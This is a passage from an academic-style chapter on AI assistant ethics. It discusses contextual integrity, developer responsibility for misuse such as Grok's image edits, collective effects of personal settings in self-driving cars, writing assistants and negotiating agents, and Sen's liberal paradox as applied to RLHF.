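| Subject | Leo | Leo |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | The hiring panel |
| Type of data | His drinking | His drinking |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to help Leo | Whatever seems relevant to the task |

Both flows carry the same type of data about the same person, so a rule based only on whether information is sensitive would treat them alike. The summary is wrong because something shared in confidence between friends has reached people who can refuse Leo a job. Marta might not want this either, in which case the assistant has failed her as well as him. If she does want it, fitting the assistant more closely to her wishes makes matters worse for Leo.

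On this theory, consent alone doesn't determine whether a flow of information violates privacy. Leo may have an account with the same company and have accepted terms that let it use information about him. According to the Stanford chapter, a flow that breaks the norms of its setting can still violate privacy when the subject has "consented" in this way. A lack of consent doesn't prove a violation either, as Marta's request for advice shows.

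The theory also accounts for the photographs on X. The woman posted her picture publicly, so the people who saw it may be the ones she had in mind. But she posted it for them to look at, and editing it to undress her breaks that transmission principle, even though the photo is public.

Leo's claim is harder to settle because contextual integrity relies on existing norms, and the norms for assistants are still forming, so there may not be one that applies yet. Marta may think of her assistant as a diary that replies, while Leo may think she has reported his drinking to a technology company. In terms of contextual integrity, they disagree about the recipient. Even so, the developer has options between remembering everything about Leo and remembering nothing. The assistant could use the information when Marta next asks how to help him and leave it out of unrelated work. That would preserve most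 of the benefit to her while sparing Leo the worst of the harm.

### Whether the user is responsible instead

A defender of unrestricted settings can object that the user does the harm. The user picked the photo, typed the request and knew what it was for. People don't blame a pencil maker for a cruel drawing, or the makers of photo-editing software for every fake. The defender can add that a company that refuses requests in case they hurt somebody treats all its customers as suspects.

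The user is responsible, but other people can be too. The EU's rules set separate conditions for providers and deployers, and criminal law applies alongside them. A professional who uses a poorly protected system for something lawful doesn't break the ban, even if the provider does. The objection therefore holds only if the developer has no duty of its own, and the Grok case gives three reasons to think it has one.

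One problem with punishing users is scale. It works tolerably well when offences are few enough for police and courts to deal with. At more than two images a second, somebody would have to identify the users behind 200,000 pictures a day, and many of those users would be abroad or anonymous. In practice, the people in the pictures would bear most of the harm without any remedy.

How easy a harm is to commit affects who commits it. Faking a convincing nude once took skill and an evening's work, which put off anyone acting on a passing impulse. With Grok, it took a one-sentence request. As in Korinek and Balwit's example of mass surveillance, the difficulty had prevented some of the harm that a rule would otherwise have had to prevent.

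The developer can also prevent the harm more easily than anyone else. The pencil maker cannot stop a particular drawing, but a company that runs a chatbot handles every request. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union list measures the company can take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Each of these changes applies to every user at once. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X also did more than supply the tool, because Grok posted the finished pictures on X, where other people could see them.

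These reasons don't make a developer answerable for everything its users do. Almost any capability can hurt somebody, and an assistant that refused every request that could conceivably hurt someone couldn't write the landlord's letter. The EU's standard is "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which is vague but doesn't require perfection. What counts as adequate also depends on how a company releases its system. If people can download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer doesn't see their requests, so it has to rely more on safeguards added during training.

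The objection is stronger in Leo's case. The assistant can't tell from Marta's message whether she is betraying a confidence or looking for help, and she knows far better than the developer what Leo would mind. What she tells the assistant is mostly her responsibility. But the company decides whether the memory turns up in unrelated tasks, who else can see it, and whether to train future models on it. Marta may not know these choices exist.

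## Finding effects that arise when many users choose alike

Some behaviours pass every question on the developer's list and still leave people worse off. Suppose 100 couples in a town want to eat out on Friday, and its restaurants have 100 tables. If each couple's assistant books one table, every couple can eat out. But people like to decide late, so they tell their assistants to book three tables and cancel two an hour beforehand. If all the couples do this, the first 33 hold 99 tables, and nearly all the others find none left when they try to book.

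No single conversation looks objectionable, and a couple without a table can't tell whose request shut them out. Couples also have little reason to stop booking extra tables, since a couple who booked only one would give up their own choice and free only two tables. To find effects like this, a developer has to compare what happens when most users choose one setting with what happens when most choose another.

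### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Self-driving cars raise the same problem with higher stakes. A car that can't stop in time might have to either run over several pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passenger. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015 preprint, published in *Science* in 2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people what the car should do and whether they would buy one that did it.

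The six online surveys ran between June and November 2015, with between 182 and 451 people in each. Participants were US residents paid 25 cents on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, so they may not represent the American public.

Most participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save many others. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for the car to kill one passenger than ten pedestrians, but approval averaged only 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. In another survey, participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a family member in the car with them than when they imagined being alone, but their average rating stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

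But the participants who imagined a family member beside them were less willing to buy a car that minimized casualties. They rated their likelihood of buying one at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. In a further survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have, but only 33 as a car they would buy themselves.

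### Letting each passenger decide

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, consider the legal consequences of letting each passenger make this choice. Their imaginary knob has three settings. In altruistic mode the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it always saves its passengers, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimizes deaths. Buyers would have much the same choice if cars were sold with different fixed settings, but a knob lets a parent change the setting when a child is on board.

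Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob partly on legal grounds. As they read the law, a driver who kills others to save himself can often plead necessity. A programmer faces no danger, so that defence may not be available, and programming a car to kill many people to save one would be very hard to justify. A passenger who sets the knob is deciding about his own life, so the defence may apply to him, although he might still have to pay compensation. They also think that people may accept self-driving cars more readily if they can choose the setting.

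Real crashes involve probabilities, so the paper also describes a knob that can be set anywhere between the extremes. Suppose a passenger gives his own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing him, and carrying straight on has a 70% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risks are 0.30 and 0.28, so the car carries on, whereas with equal weights it would swerve. If he raises the weight on his own life to 0.95, the car will carry on even when that is certain to kill the pedestrian and swerving has only a 10% chance of killing him. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal. They think each legal system would have to limit how selfish the setting could be, and that a manufacturer whose knob allowed settings past the limit would be liable along with the passenger.

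Legal settings could still make everyone less safe. Contissa and colleagues cite Gogoll and Müller, who argue that one mandatory setting would serve society better than personal ones. Their argument rests on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by making a particular choice, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if they all make it than if none do.

For example, in an invented town of a million people, everybody travels both by car and on foot. Ten times a year, a car cannot avoid killing either its one passenger or five pedestrians. The table gives the yearly risk that Ana, a resident, dies this way, in chances per million.

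| Ana's car | Everyone else's cars minimize deaths | Everyone else's cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimizes deaths | 10 | 60 |
| Protects its passenger | 0 | 50 |

Ana lowers her own risk by ten in a million if her car protects her, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons the same way, each person's risk is 50 in a million, when it could have been 10. When Ana turns the knob, nobody can tell which pedestrians will die, and her own car will probably never have to choose between her and a pedestrian.

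The example depends on everyone walking and driving about equally. A man who never walks has no risk when every car protects its passenger and a risk of ten in a million when every car minimizes deaths, so making that second setting mandatory would leave him worse off. A woman who only ever walks bears the full risk from other people's cars and has no car setting to choose. In their case, the interests of drivers and pedestrians conflict, so a common setting would not benefit everyone.

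### How far the dilemma holds

In Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, average support for legally requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice their passengers was below the midpoint of the scale, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a rule and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but also counterproductive, since it could delay a technology that prevents many other crashes.

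A rough calculation shows how the delay could outweigh the benefit. Suppose ordinary cars would kill 100 people a year in Ana's town if everyone drove one, and self-driving cars kill people only in the ten emergencies. If 59% of people bought self-driving cars that protect the passenger, about 70 people would die each year. If a rule required self-driving cars to minimize deaths and only 21% of people bought them, about 81 would die. But people may not buy what they say they would in a survey, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that attitudes at the start of a new public debate may not last.

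*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same surveys. Participants who imagined themselves alone in the car slightly preferred to buy a car that minimized casualties, and cars carry well under 1.5 people on average, so the driver is alone on most journeys. But people don't necessarily choose a car for their typical journey. A parent who drives to work alone and also takes the children to school may choose a car with the children in mind. The survey with the 100 points also found people reluctant to buy a car that would kill its own passenger.

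The dilemma may also be weaker when the stakes are less extreme. Krügel reports a later, representative survey in Germany, in which people used interactive pictures of traffic to show how a self-driving car should manoeuvre. Participants were willing to take on some risk to benefit other road users. These choices are closer to everyday driving decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. But the choices had no real consequences for the participants, and accepting a slightly higher risk is much easier than buying a car that might be programmed to sacrifice you.

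*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and argues that cars should have no ethics settings. But a car without them would still have to move somehow. Krügel points out that self-driving cars distribute risk between road users whether or not anyone has explicitly programmed them to, and that a simple rule such as "hit the brakes" doesn't avoid the question of how to distribute it. For example, a car that always stays in the middle of its lane gives a cyclist less room than one that moves away.

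The table for Ana's town shows why an ordinary product trial would miss the problem. If a company gave half its customers each setting at random and compared how safe they were, it would be comparing the two figures in one column, and in both columns the setting that protects the passenger looks better by ten in a million. The company needs to compare 10, the figure when everyone's car minimizes deaths, with 50, the figure when nobody's does. To do that, it would have to give everybody in some towns one setting and everybody in other towns the other, then count all the casualties, including pedestrians who have never been its customers. Since these emergencies are rare, it could also replay recorded near-misses in a simulator under each setting.

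The same design works for the restaurant bookings. A developer could limit assistants to one booking in some towns and allow three in others, then count how many people in each town get a table. An easier check is to ask users which setting they want for themselves and which they want for other people. If the answers differ, as they did in the survey with the 100 points, users' own setting probably harms others in ways that their satisfaction with it doesn't show.

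### Writers who become more alike

People do harm with the cars by choosing a different setting for themselves than they want others to have. When many people use the same writing assistant, the danger is that their writing becomes less varied. Suppose a council asks residents whether to close a street to cars, and three hundred of them have an assistant write their replies. Each reply is clearer than the resident could have made it, but if the assistant turns firm opinions into balanced discussions, the council can't tell how many residents want the street closed.

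Research on these effects began with creative writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Doshi and Hauser found that AI made individual writers more creative but reduced the variety of their stories as a group.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked at opinions as well as style. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and told the other 45 not to use one. Twenty-seven of the 55 relied heavily on the assistant, and the rest used it for little or none of the text.

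The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people with no assistant. This is a relative increase, equivalent to going from 30 neutral essays in 100 to about 51. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who had written without help, so a developer who asked only about satisfaction would have found no problem.

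The experiment doesn't prove that heavy use made the essays neutral. Access to the assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm view about money may have been happier to let it do the writing. The light users' essays resembled those of people with no assistant, which fits either explanation. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would be fairer, although the light users would dilute any effect.

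Abdulhai and colleagues' second study avoids this problem by starting from the same drafts. It used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised a draft after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the drafts and comments to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models changed the essays more and moved them in a common direction, while the students' modest changes took their essays in different directions. The models made worrying shifts even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

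One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the advantages didn't outweigh the drawbacks. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku edited the grammar, it kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. When asked for a general revision, the models also removed 40–60% of the pronouns, making the essays less personal. A student using the models could have rejected such edits, so the study shows how the models change a text rather than what writers would submit.

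The effects can reach people who never used the assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues also studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2026. A detection program had classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI-generated review. Scores in the AI-generated reviews were a point higher on average. These reviews also focused less on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work and use it at a larger scale.

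Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so better papers can't explain the higher scores. More lenient reviewers might be more likely to use AI, and the detector makes mistakes. But if the difference comes from the AI, a paper with four reviews gains a quarter of a point for each reviewer who has AI write the review. If most reviewers did this, the field would start to reward different research without anyone deciding that it should.

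To detect a loss of variety, a developer can collect users' texts on the same subject, measure how much each pair differs, and compare the average with that for texts written without the assistant. Greater similarity is not always harmful, since correcting everybody's spelling also makes texts more alike. To detect changes of opinion, the developer can ask people for their view before they open the assistant and check whether the finished text expresses it.

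### Why writers may give up too much of their style

Some uniformity is useful, since readers find familiar writing easier to follow. Thejaswi and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether writers who each choose sensibly will end up with too much of it. They describe a style by how often a writer uses each word, construction or connecting phrase. Each writer has a preferred style and decides how far to move from it towards the assistant's. The writer's payoff is

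−(b/2) × (distance from the assistant's style)²
−(c/2) × (distance from the writer's preferred style)²
+(θ/2) × (average squared distance from other writers' styles)

The number b is how much the writer gains from being easy to read and sounding polished, c is how much she dislikes departing from her own style, and θ is how much she values being different from other writers.

Assume that all writers have the same b, c and θ, that their preferred styles are all the same distance d from the assistant's, and that each departs from it in an unrelated direction. If a writer keeps a share s of her own style, the part of her payoff that depends on her own choice is

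(d²/2) × [(θ − b)s² − c(1 − s)²]

When b is greater than θ, this is highest at s = c/(b + c − θ). But the difference between their styles makes both Ana and Ben distinctive, so when Ana moves towards the assistant's style, Ben stands out less too, and she has no reason to count his loss. Counting everyone's payoff doubles the value of her distinctiveness, so the best share for the group is s = c/(b + c − 2θ), as long as b is greater than 2θ.

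With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, each writer keeps a third of her own style, though keeping half would be best for the group. Thejaswi and colleagues call this loss the price of monoculture, which they define as the variety at the group's best choice divided by the variety that writers actually choose. If variety is measured by squared distances, the price here is 2.25. It can grow without limit as writers care less about keeping their own style and more about being different from others.

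A large loss of variety can come with only a small loss of welfare. In the same example, writers who choose for themselves still get eight-ninths of the largest possible gain over everyone keeping their whole style. If writers don't care about being different, θ is zero and their own choices are best for the group. If θ is at least as large as b, nobody gives up any of their style. When b is more than θ but no more than 2θ, every writer moves towards the assistant's style, although the group would do best if none of them did.

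When two people depart from the assistant's style in the same direction, one person's conformity can help the other stand out. Say the assistant's sentences average 15 words, Ana's 20 and Ben's 30. If Ana cuts hers to 18, the gap between her and Ben grows from 10 words to 12, so he stands out more. Ana's conformity helps Ben because she was already closer to the assistant than he was. Thejaswi and colleagues therefore don't claim that conformity always harms other writers.

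Real writers probably differ from an assistant in some of the same ways. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study of student essays, all three models cut pronouns and moved the essays towards a region of meaning and style where no student's essay had been. If human writers are all more personal than the models, the assumption that their styles differ from the models' in unrelated directions is wrong, and the loss could be smaller than the formulas suggest. But the payoffs leave out readers, who may value variety but have no say in how people write, and including them would make the loss larger. Nobody has yet measured b, c and θ for actual writers, so the model explains how too much conformity could happen but not how much there is.

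### When personalization preserves variety

In writing, personalization could do more than Gârbacea claims, because an assistant that helps Ana keep her own style also preserves variety for Ben and for their readers.

Whether it does depends on what the assistant learns from. Thejaswi and colleagues compare a shared assistant with personal ones that each learn partly from their own user's writing and partly from everybody's. If writers move halfway towards their assistant's style, a shared assistant leaves them with half of their original differences. Personal assistants do better as more of their updating comes from the individual user:

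| Share of learning that comes from the user's own writing | Differences between writers that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Two-thirds | 75% |
| All | 100% |

Giving everybody a personal assistant therefore does nothing for variety if all the assistants learn from the same pool of text. Thejaswi and colleagues found the same in simulations of 100 writers, with about three times as much variety when each assistant learned only from its own user as when all of them learned only from the pool. They chose the simulation's numbers to illustrate the theory, so the threefold difference is not a forecast.

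Fully personal assistants would still leave two problems. The model covers style but not opinions, so an assistant could copy Ana's long sentences perfectly while making her argument neutral. Ana might also want to sound like everyone else because her reviewers or employers reward it. A personalized assistant would then help her conform more efficiently, and Ben would still lose some of his distinctiveness. Personalization protects variety against an assistant that imposes its own style, but much less when users have their own reasons to conform.

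People may not need a personalized assistant to keep their voice. In the essay experiment, those who used the assistant mainly for information or advice wrote much like those who had no assistant. They may have been more independent writers to begin with, so a developer could test this by randomly assigning people to an assistant that comments on drafts or one that rewrites them, then comparing their essays.

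### Assistants that bargain for their users

Assistants can also affect people by negotiating with each other. Suppose Ben is selling a bicycle and Chloe wants to buy it, and both leave the bargaining to their assistants. Ben would accept as little as £300 and Chloe would pay up to £400, so a sale creates £100 of value for them to divide. Each can set their assistant to be moderate or tough. A tough assistant opens with an extreme price, concedes slowly and is ready to walk away.

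Assume that two moderate assistants split the £100 equally, that a tough one gets £80 of it from a moderate one, and that two tough ones fail to agree half the time but otherwise split it equally. These are the average gains:

| | Chloe's assistant is moderate | Chloe's assistant is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's assistant is moderate | Ben £50, Chloe £50 | Ben £20, Chloe £80 |
| Ben's assistant is tough | Ben £80, Chloe £20 | Ben £25, Chloe £25 |

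Each of them does better with the tough assistant, whatever the other chooses, but if both choose it they get half of what they would have got with two moderate assistants. This is the same trap as in Ana's town. A single tough assistant only moves money from one side to the other, so the two gains still add up to £100. When tough assistants become common, value is lost because sales that would have suited both people fall through.

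The result depends on how often tough assistants fail to agree with each other. If they failed more than 60% of the time, each would average less than £20, and a user facing a tough assistant would do better with a moderate one. This would limit, to some extent, how many users chose tough assistants. If tough assistants nearly always agreed in the end, little would be lost. A developer needs to know this failure rate before deciding whether a tougher setting is a problem.

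Ben's wish for a tough negotiator is more plausibly his own business than his wish for a car that protects him at a pedestrian's expense. Chloe agreed to bargain, expects him to want a high price, and can walk away. Unless failed sales become common, her interest in paying less isn't a good reason to object to his setting. Each person's choice still affects the other, but people already accept this when they hire an agent or haggle for themselves.

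Candour is different. Ben's assistant can keep quiet about the lowest price he would accept, and Chloe's can keep quiet about the highest she would pay, as is normal in bargaining. But if Ben's assistant invents a rival buyer or claims that a worn part is new, Chloe is no longer agreeing to the deal she thinks she is getting. That deception wrongs Chloe and also affects sellers who have never met her.

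Suppose 100 people are each selling an electric bicycle, and 50 of the bicycles have new batteries. Buyers will pay £60 extra for a new battery, but can't check whether it's new before they buy. If every seller's AI assistant is truthful, the 50 sellers with new batteries can each get the extra £60. If one other seller's assistant lies, 50 of the 51 claims are still true, and buyers who know this will pay about £58.80 extra. The seller whose assistant lied gains the full £58.80, while each honest seller loses little more than a pound. If the assistants of all 50 sellers with old batteries lie, half the claims are false and the extra falls to £30. Honest sellers then lose half the value of their new batteries, and some may decide not to sell.

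A person who lies has to do it again in each sale and may feel uncomfortable about it, while an assistant's setting applies to every sale at once. If a developer made dishonesty the default in a popular assistant, thousands of sellers could change their behaviour on the same day. So although markets have survived people bluffing, the case for leaving the choice to each user is much weaker for lying than for toughness.

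Satisfaction scores would be especially misleading here if the developer collected them after completed sales. When two tough assistants do agree, each user gains £50, the same as with moderate assistants. All of the loss comes from sales that fail, which the scores would leave out.

A better test would give assistants known limits, such as Ben's £300 and Chloe's £400, and try every combination of settings on the two sides. The developer could then record how often a worthwhile sale fails and how much both sides gain per attempt, counting each failure as zero. If the assistants were also given known facts about the goods, the developer could count their false claims. In a real market, the developer could track how much extra buyers pay for a claim they can't check. If the premium for a new battery falls while new batteries are as useful and as scarce as before, buyers may have stopped believing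 sellers' assistants.

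## Deciding whether preferences about other people's assistants count

Someone who can't get a restaurant table is worse off whatever they think of other people's choices, but other complaints depend entirely on what the complainer thinks of those choices. Suppose Ann asks her assistant for a story that mocks a religion, reads it alone and deletes it. Ben, a believer, will never see the story, but it upsets him that assistants write such things. If his distress counts as an effect on him, Ann's choice isn't independent, and neither is any other choice she makes that somebody dislikes.

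Many mild dislikes can also outweigh one strong wish. If the story is worth 100 points to Ann and each person who disapproves of it loses a hundredth of a point, total welfare is higher without the story once 10,001 people disapprove. That is a small fraction of the millions of people who use a popular assistant.

In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, the legal scholar Chang (2000) recounts a graver case that the philosopher Bernard Williams used against utilitarianism, the view that the best choice is the one with the highest total welfare. Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that they were disturbed just to know that a small minority was present. Removing the minority could then increase total welfare. R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, replied that nobody's real hatred is intense enough for this, so the case is too fantastic to test a moral theory. Chang answers that the hatred needn't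 be unusually intense if the majority is large enough.

### Four reasons for objecting

Ignoring every preference about other people's assistants would also be a mistake. Stanford's examples of nosy preferences also include wanting other people to have their private data protected and to be treated fairly. People can have at least four reasons for such preferences.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
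| Harm | Ben doesn't want his neighbour to have bomb-making instructions, because a bomb could kill him |
| Offence | Ben hates the thought of Ann reading blasphemy in private |
| Concern for another's good | Ann's sister fears that violent stories are making Ann's insomnia worse |
| Equal treatment | Chloe objects that the assistant gives fuller legal help to people with English-sounding names |

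One way to identify harm is to ask whether the objector would still lose something if they had no opinion about how other people should behave. A bomb would injure Ben whatever his opinions, but Ann's private story affects him only because he disapproves of it. If she posted the story where he reads the news, he would have to see it, and he could object to that without wanting a say in what she reads in private.

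Chloe wouldn't lose anything herself, but the people who get worse legal help would. They have a claim to equal treatment whether or not bystanders like Chloe support it. The sister's worry is about Ann's interests, so it matters whether the sister is right about them and whether Ann still wants the stories when she knows the risk.

People can also confuse these reasons when they talk about overriding a user. Stanford's *Whose?*, another chapter of the same textbook, asks whether an assistant should help a harsh reviewer of scientific papers stay harsh or nudge him towards constructive comments. It calls the nudge "illiberal assistance". But the reviews also affect the scientists who wrote the papers, so a developer could have a reason for the nudge besides disapproving of the reviewer's manner.

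### Sen's liberal paradox

Nosy preferences can cause a contradiction even if people control only a small part of their own lives. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) with an example about two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The same example works with an assistant in place of the book.

Suppose an AI assistant can write one explicit story, for Ann, for Ben or for nobody. Ann would most like nobody to have it, but she would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it. Ben would most like Ann to have it, because her shock would amuse him, and he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

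| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Nobody | Ann | Ben |
| Ben | Ann | Ben | Nobody |

The developer wants to rank the three options for the two of them, while letting each decide about their own reading.

1. "Ann" and "nobody" differ only in whether Ann gets the story, so she decides between them. She prefers "nobody", which therefore ranks above "Ann".
2. "Ben" and "nobody" differ only in whether Ben gets the story, so he decides. He prefers "Ben", which therefore ranks above "nobody".
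3. Ann and Ben both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so "Ann" ranks above "Ben".

"Ann" now ranks above "Ben", "Ben" above "nobody", and "nobody" above "Ann". Whichever option the developer picks, another one ranks above it.

The proof relies on these assumptions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure has to work for any rankings people might have, including nosy ones.
- **Minimal liberalism.** At least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of options.
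- **The Pareto condition.** If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- **A best option.** The ranking must leave at least one option that no other option beats.

The paradox still arises if Ann and Ben each have an assistant that can write them a story, which makes their choices independent. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that the choices in Sen's original case aren't independent, because at most one person can read the book. Suppose Ann loses one point if she reads a story and two points if Ben reads one, while Ben gains one point if he reads a story and two points if Ann reads one.

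| | Ben reads | Ben doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| Ann reads | Ann −3, Ben 3 | Ann −1, Ben 2 |
| Ann doesn't read | Ann −2, Ben 1 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |

Ann does better by not reading, whatever Ben does, and Ben does better by reading, whatever Ann does. If both choose freely, only Ben reads, so Ann scores −2 and Ben scores 1. Both would prefer that only Ann read, which would give Ann −1 and Ben 2. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, although each person only chooses whether to read in private.

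If neither cared what the other read, Ann would still choose not to read and Ben would still choose to, but neither would want to change the result. So the conflict comes from their preferences about each other's reading, and giving each a separate assistant doesn't remove it.

### Whether the theorem favours personal assistants

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Sen's theorem to RLHF by treating the people who compare an assistant's answers as voters. He argues that a voting procedure that respects unanimous preferences can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one voter. An example of such a preference is a student wanting a classroom assistant to avoid language she considers racist. Mishra thinks other users should have no say in this. He concludes that any assistant built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and he recommends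 encouraging smaller developers to build models for narrow groups of users.

Reddy's student essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, uses this argument against Korinek and Balwit, who suggest that AI systems should fall back on fundamental rights where society has no agreed ranking. Reddy replies that, by Sen's theorem, respecting several people's rights inevitably conflicts with the Pareto condition. The essay favours direct alignment, with "individually tailored AIs" for different users, while "mitigating potential externalities".

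Sen's theorem doesn't support this preference for personal assistants. In the example with two stories, Ann and Ben have the same conflict when each has their own assistant. Dividing users into like-minded groups might reduce conflict within each group, but members of one group can still object to what another group's assistant writes.

Mishra and Reddy also claim more than the theorem proves. It shows that every procedure fails for some combination of preferences, not that real users have that combination or that every user will suffer. If Ben would rather read the one story himself than give it to Ann, the third step of the proof no longer holds, and the developer can rank "Ben" first, "nobody" second and "Ann" last. Among a million users, one person who preferred "Ben" to "Ann" would also block that step. The Pareto condition therefore seldom threatens private choices on a popular assistant,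 and adding up a million mild dislikes is a more realistic threat to them.

Mishra's example doesn't produce a contradiction. Two people rank three possible answers about a political party, which are that it is fascist (1), that it isn't (2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (3). One ranks them 3, 1, 2 and the other 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting their individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. That gives the consistent order 2, 3, 1. The Pareto condition doesn't change this order, because the two people agree only that 3 is better than 1. There would be a cycle only if both preferred 1 to 2. This error doesn't affect Sen's theorem, but it means the example doesn't show that the theorem applies to RLHF.

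It is also unclear why either person should have a private right over the answer. If one model must give everyone the same answer about a party, that answer isn't anybody's personal business. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) makes this point about government surveillance. Letting individuals decide is sensible if the options differ in the colour of somebody's wallpaper, but applying Sen's condition to surveillance policy would let at least two individuals dictate parts of it. If the model can answer each person differently, each can have the answer they prefer, and any remaining conflict is over what the other person sees. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* also warns that well-known results about voting don't apply directly to RLHF because the two differ.

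Personal assistants may still be the right choice for private matters, but the support for this comes from the earlier proof about independent choices, which assumes that nobody's welfare depends on another person's setting. Reddy's argument therefore depends mostly on its condition about externalities. If Ben's distress at Ann's reading counts as an externality, mitigating it means restricting the assistant that Reddy wants to tailor to her. Otherwise, the argument needs a reason for not counting it.

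### Letting people give up a right

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping the Pareto condition and letting people waive their rights. In the example with one story, Ann can agree to read it if Ben agrees not to. Both prefer this to Ben reading it, and neither gives up a right unwillingly. Chang defends this solution, arguing that it is itself illiberal to stop two adults from making a harmless bargain because one dislikes their motives.

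Sen objected that personal rights would then always give way to meddling. Chang replies that a right gives way only when its holder puts their own nosy preference ahead of it. Ann gives up her choice not to read because she cares more about keeping the story from Ben. Under Gibbard's system, Ben can't take away her choice without her agreement, so nosy preferences can affect the outcome but can't override another person's right.

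Sen also objects that Ben can't make sure Ann reads the story once she has it. A developer could enforce Ben's half of the bargain by having his assistant refuse to write him a story, but no setting can make Ann read hers. Chang accepts that enforcement may be difficult but points out that this doesn't make the bargain undesirable. According to Chang, people who cheat can also manipulate Gibbard's system, a problem Karni (1976) explores in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*. A developer would be safer relying on agreements that people actually make than inferring from their stated rankings which rights they would waive.

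Sen also imagined that Ben might refuse the bargain on principle, because he thinks Ann's reading is her own business. Both might have been happier with the bargain, so if the Pareto condition is about happiness, his refusal violates it. Chang thinks the condition should respect the preference Ben acts on, including his political principles. Once he refuses, the two no longer agree that "Ann" is better than "Ben", so there is no unanimous preference to override.

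### Treating rights as permitted moves

In Sen's proof, Ann's right affects how society ranks two outcomes. As Chang explains, Robert Nozick instead held that people first fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that society can then use a ranking only to choose among the possibilities that remain. Later theorists, including Peter Gärdenfors, developed the related idea that a right is a set of permitted moves in a game.

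On this view, Ann and Ben each have a right to choose whether to ask for the story. The rules must also cover what happens if both ask, for example by giving the story to whoever asks first. Ann doesn't ask, Ben does, and he gets it. Respecting Ann's right didn't require ranking the outcome where nobody gets the story above the one where she gets it, so there is no cycle.

This describes how people use an assistant better than Sen's rankings do, since users make requests and don't dictate how society ranks the results. It resolves the contradiction but still leaves Ann and Ben with an outcome that both would exchange for another. The developer also can't use it to decide which moves to permit. A person can ask for bomb-making instructions as easily as for a story, and the developer needs a separate argument for rules that treat the two requests differently.

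Ungureanu agrees that Sen's framework cannot represent Nozick's constraints, but argues that the solution Nozick offers is inconsistent with Nozick's own theory of natural rights. Ungureanu proposes a different solution in a framework that includes more information.

### Setting the Pareto condition aside

Sen answered that society should sometimes refuse a change that everybody prefers, if they prefer it for illiberal reasons. In the example, Ann wants to read the story only to keep it from Ben, and Ben wants her to read it only to enjoy her discomfort. If the developer ignores this agreement, the third step no longer applies and the ranking is "Ben" first, then "nobody", then "Ann".

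The ranking is then consistent, but the developer gives Ben the story when both would rather Ann had it. Sen conceded that there is something compelling about a preference shared by a whole community. According to Chang, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell go further and argue that any principle of fairness that gives weight to anything besides people's overall welfare will sometimes require making everyone worse off, which they take as a reason to reject all such principles.

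Chang disagrees with both sides, because a theory can put the Pareto condition first and use fairness only where people's preferences conflict. It would then allow Ann and Ben's bargain, because both want it, but would not let Ben's disapproval count against a story that Ann wants to read. This answer is more useful for a developer, because it gives no weight to nosy preferences when users disagree, which is common, and respects them in the rare case where everybody agrees. But it needs a test for which preferences to leave out when people disagree.

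### Three tests for leaving preferences out

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, not merely for their own good. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (2019) interprets this formally to mean that a change is acceptable if every member of some group prefers it, at least one strictly, and it doesn't reduce the welfare of anyone outside the group. Ann's story can pass this test even if Ben would vote against it.

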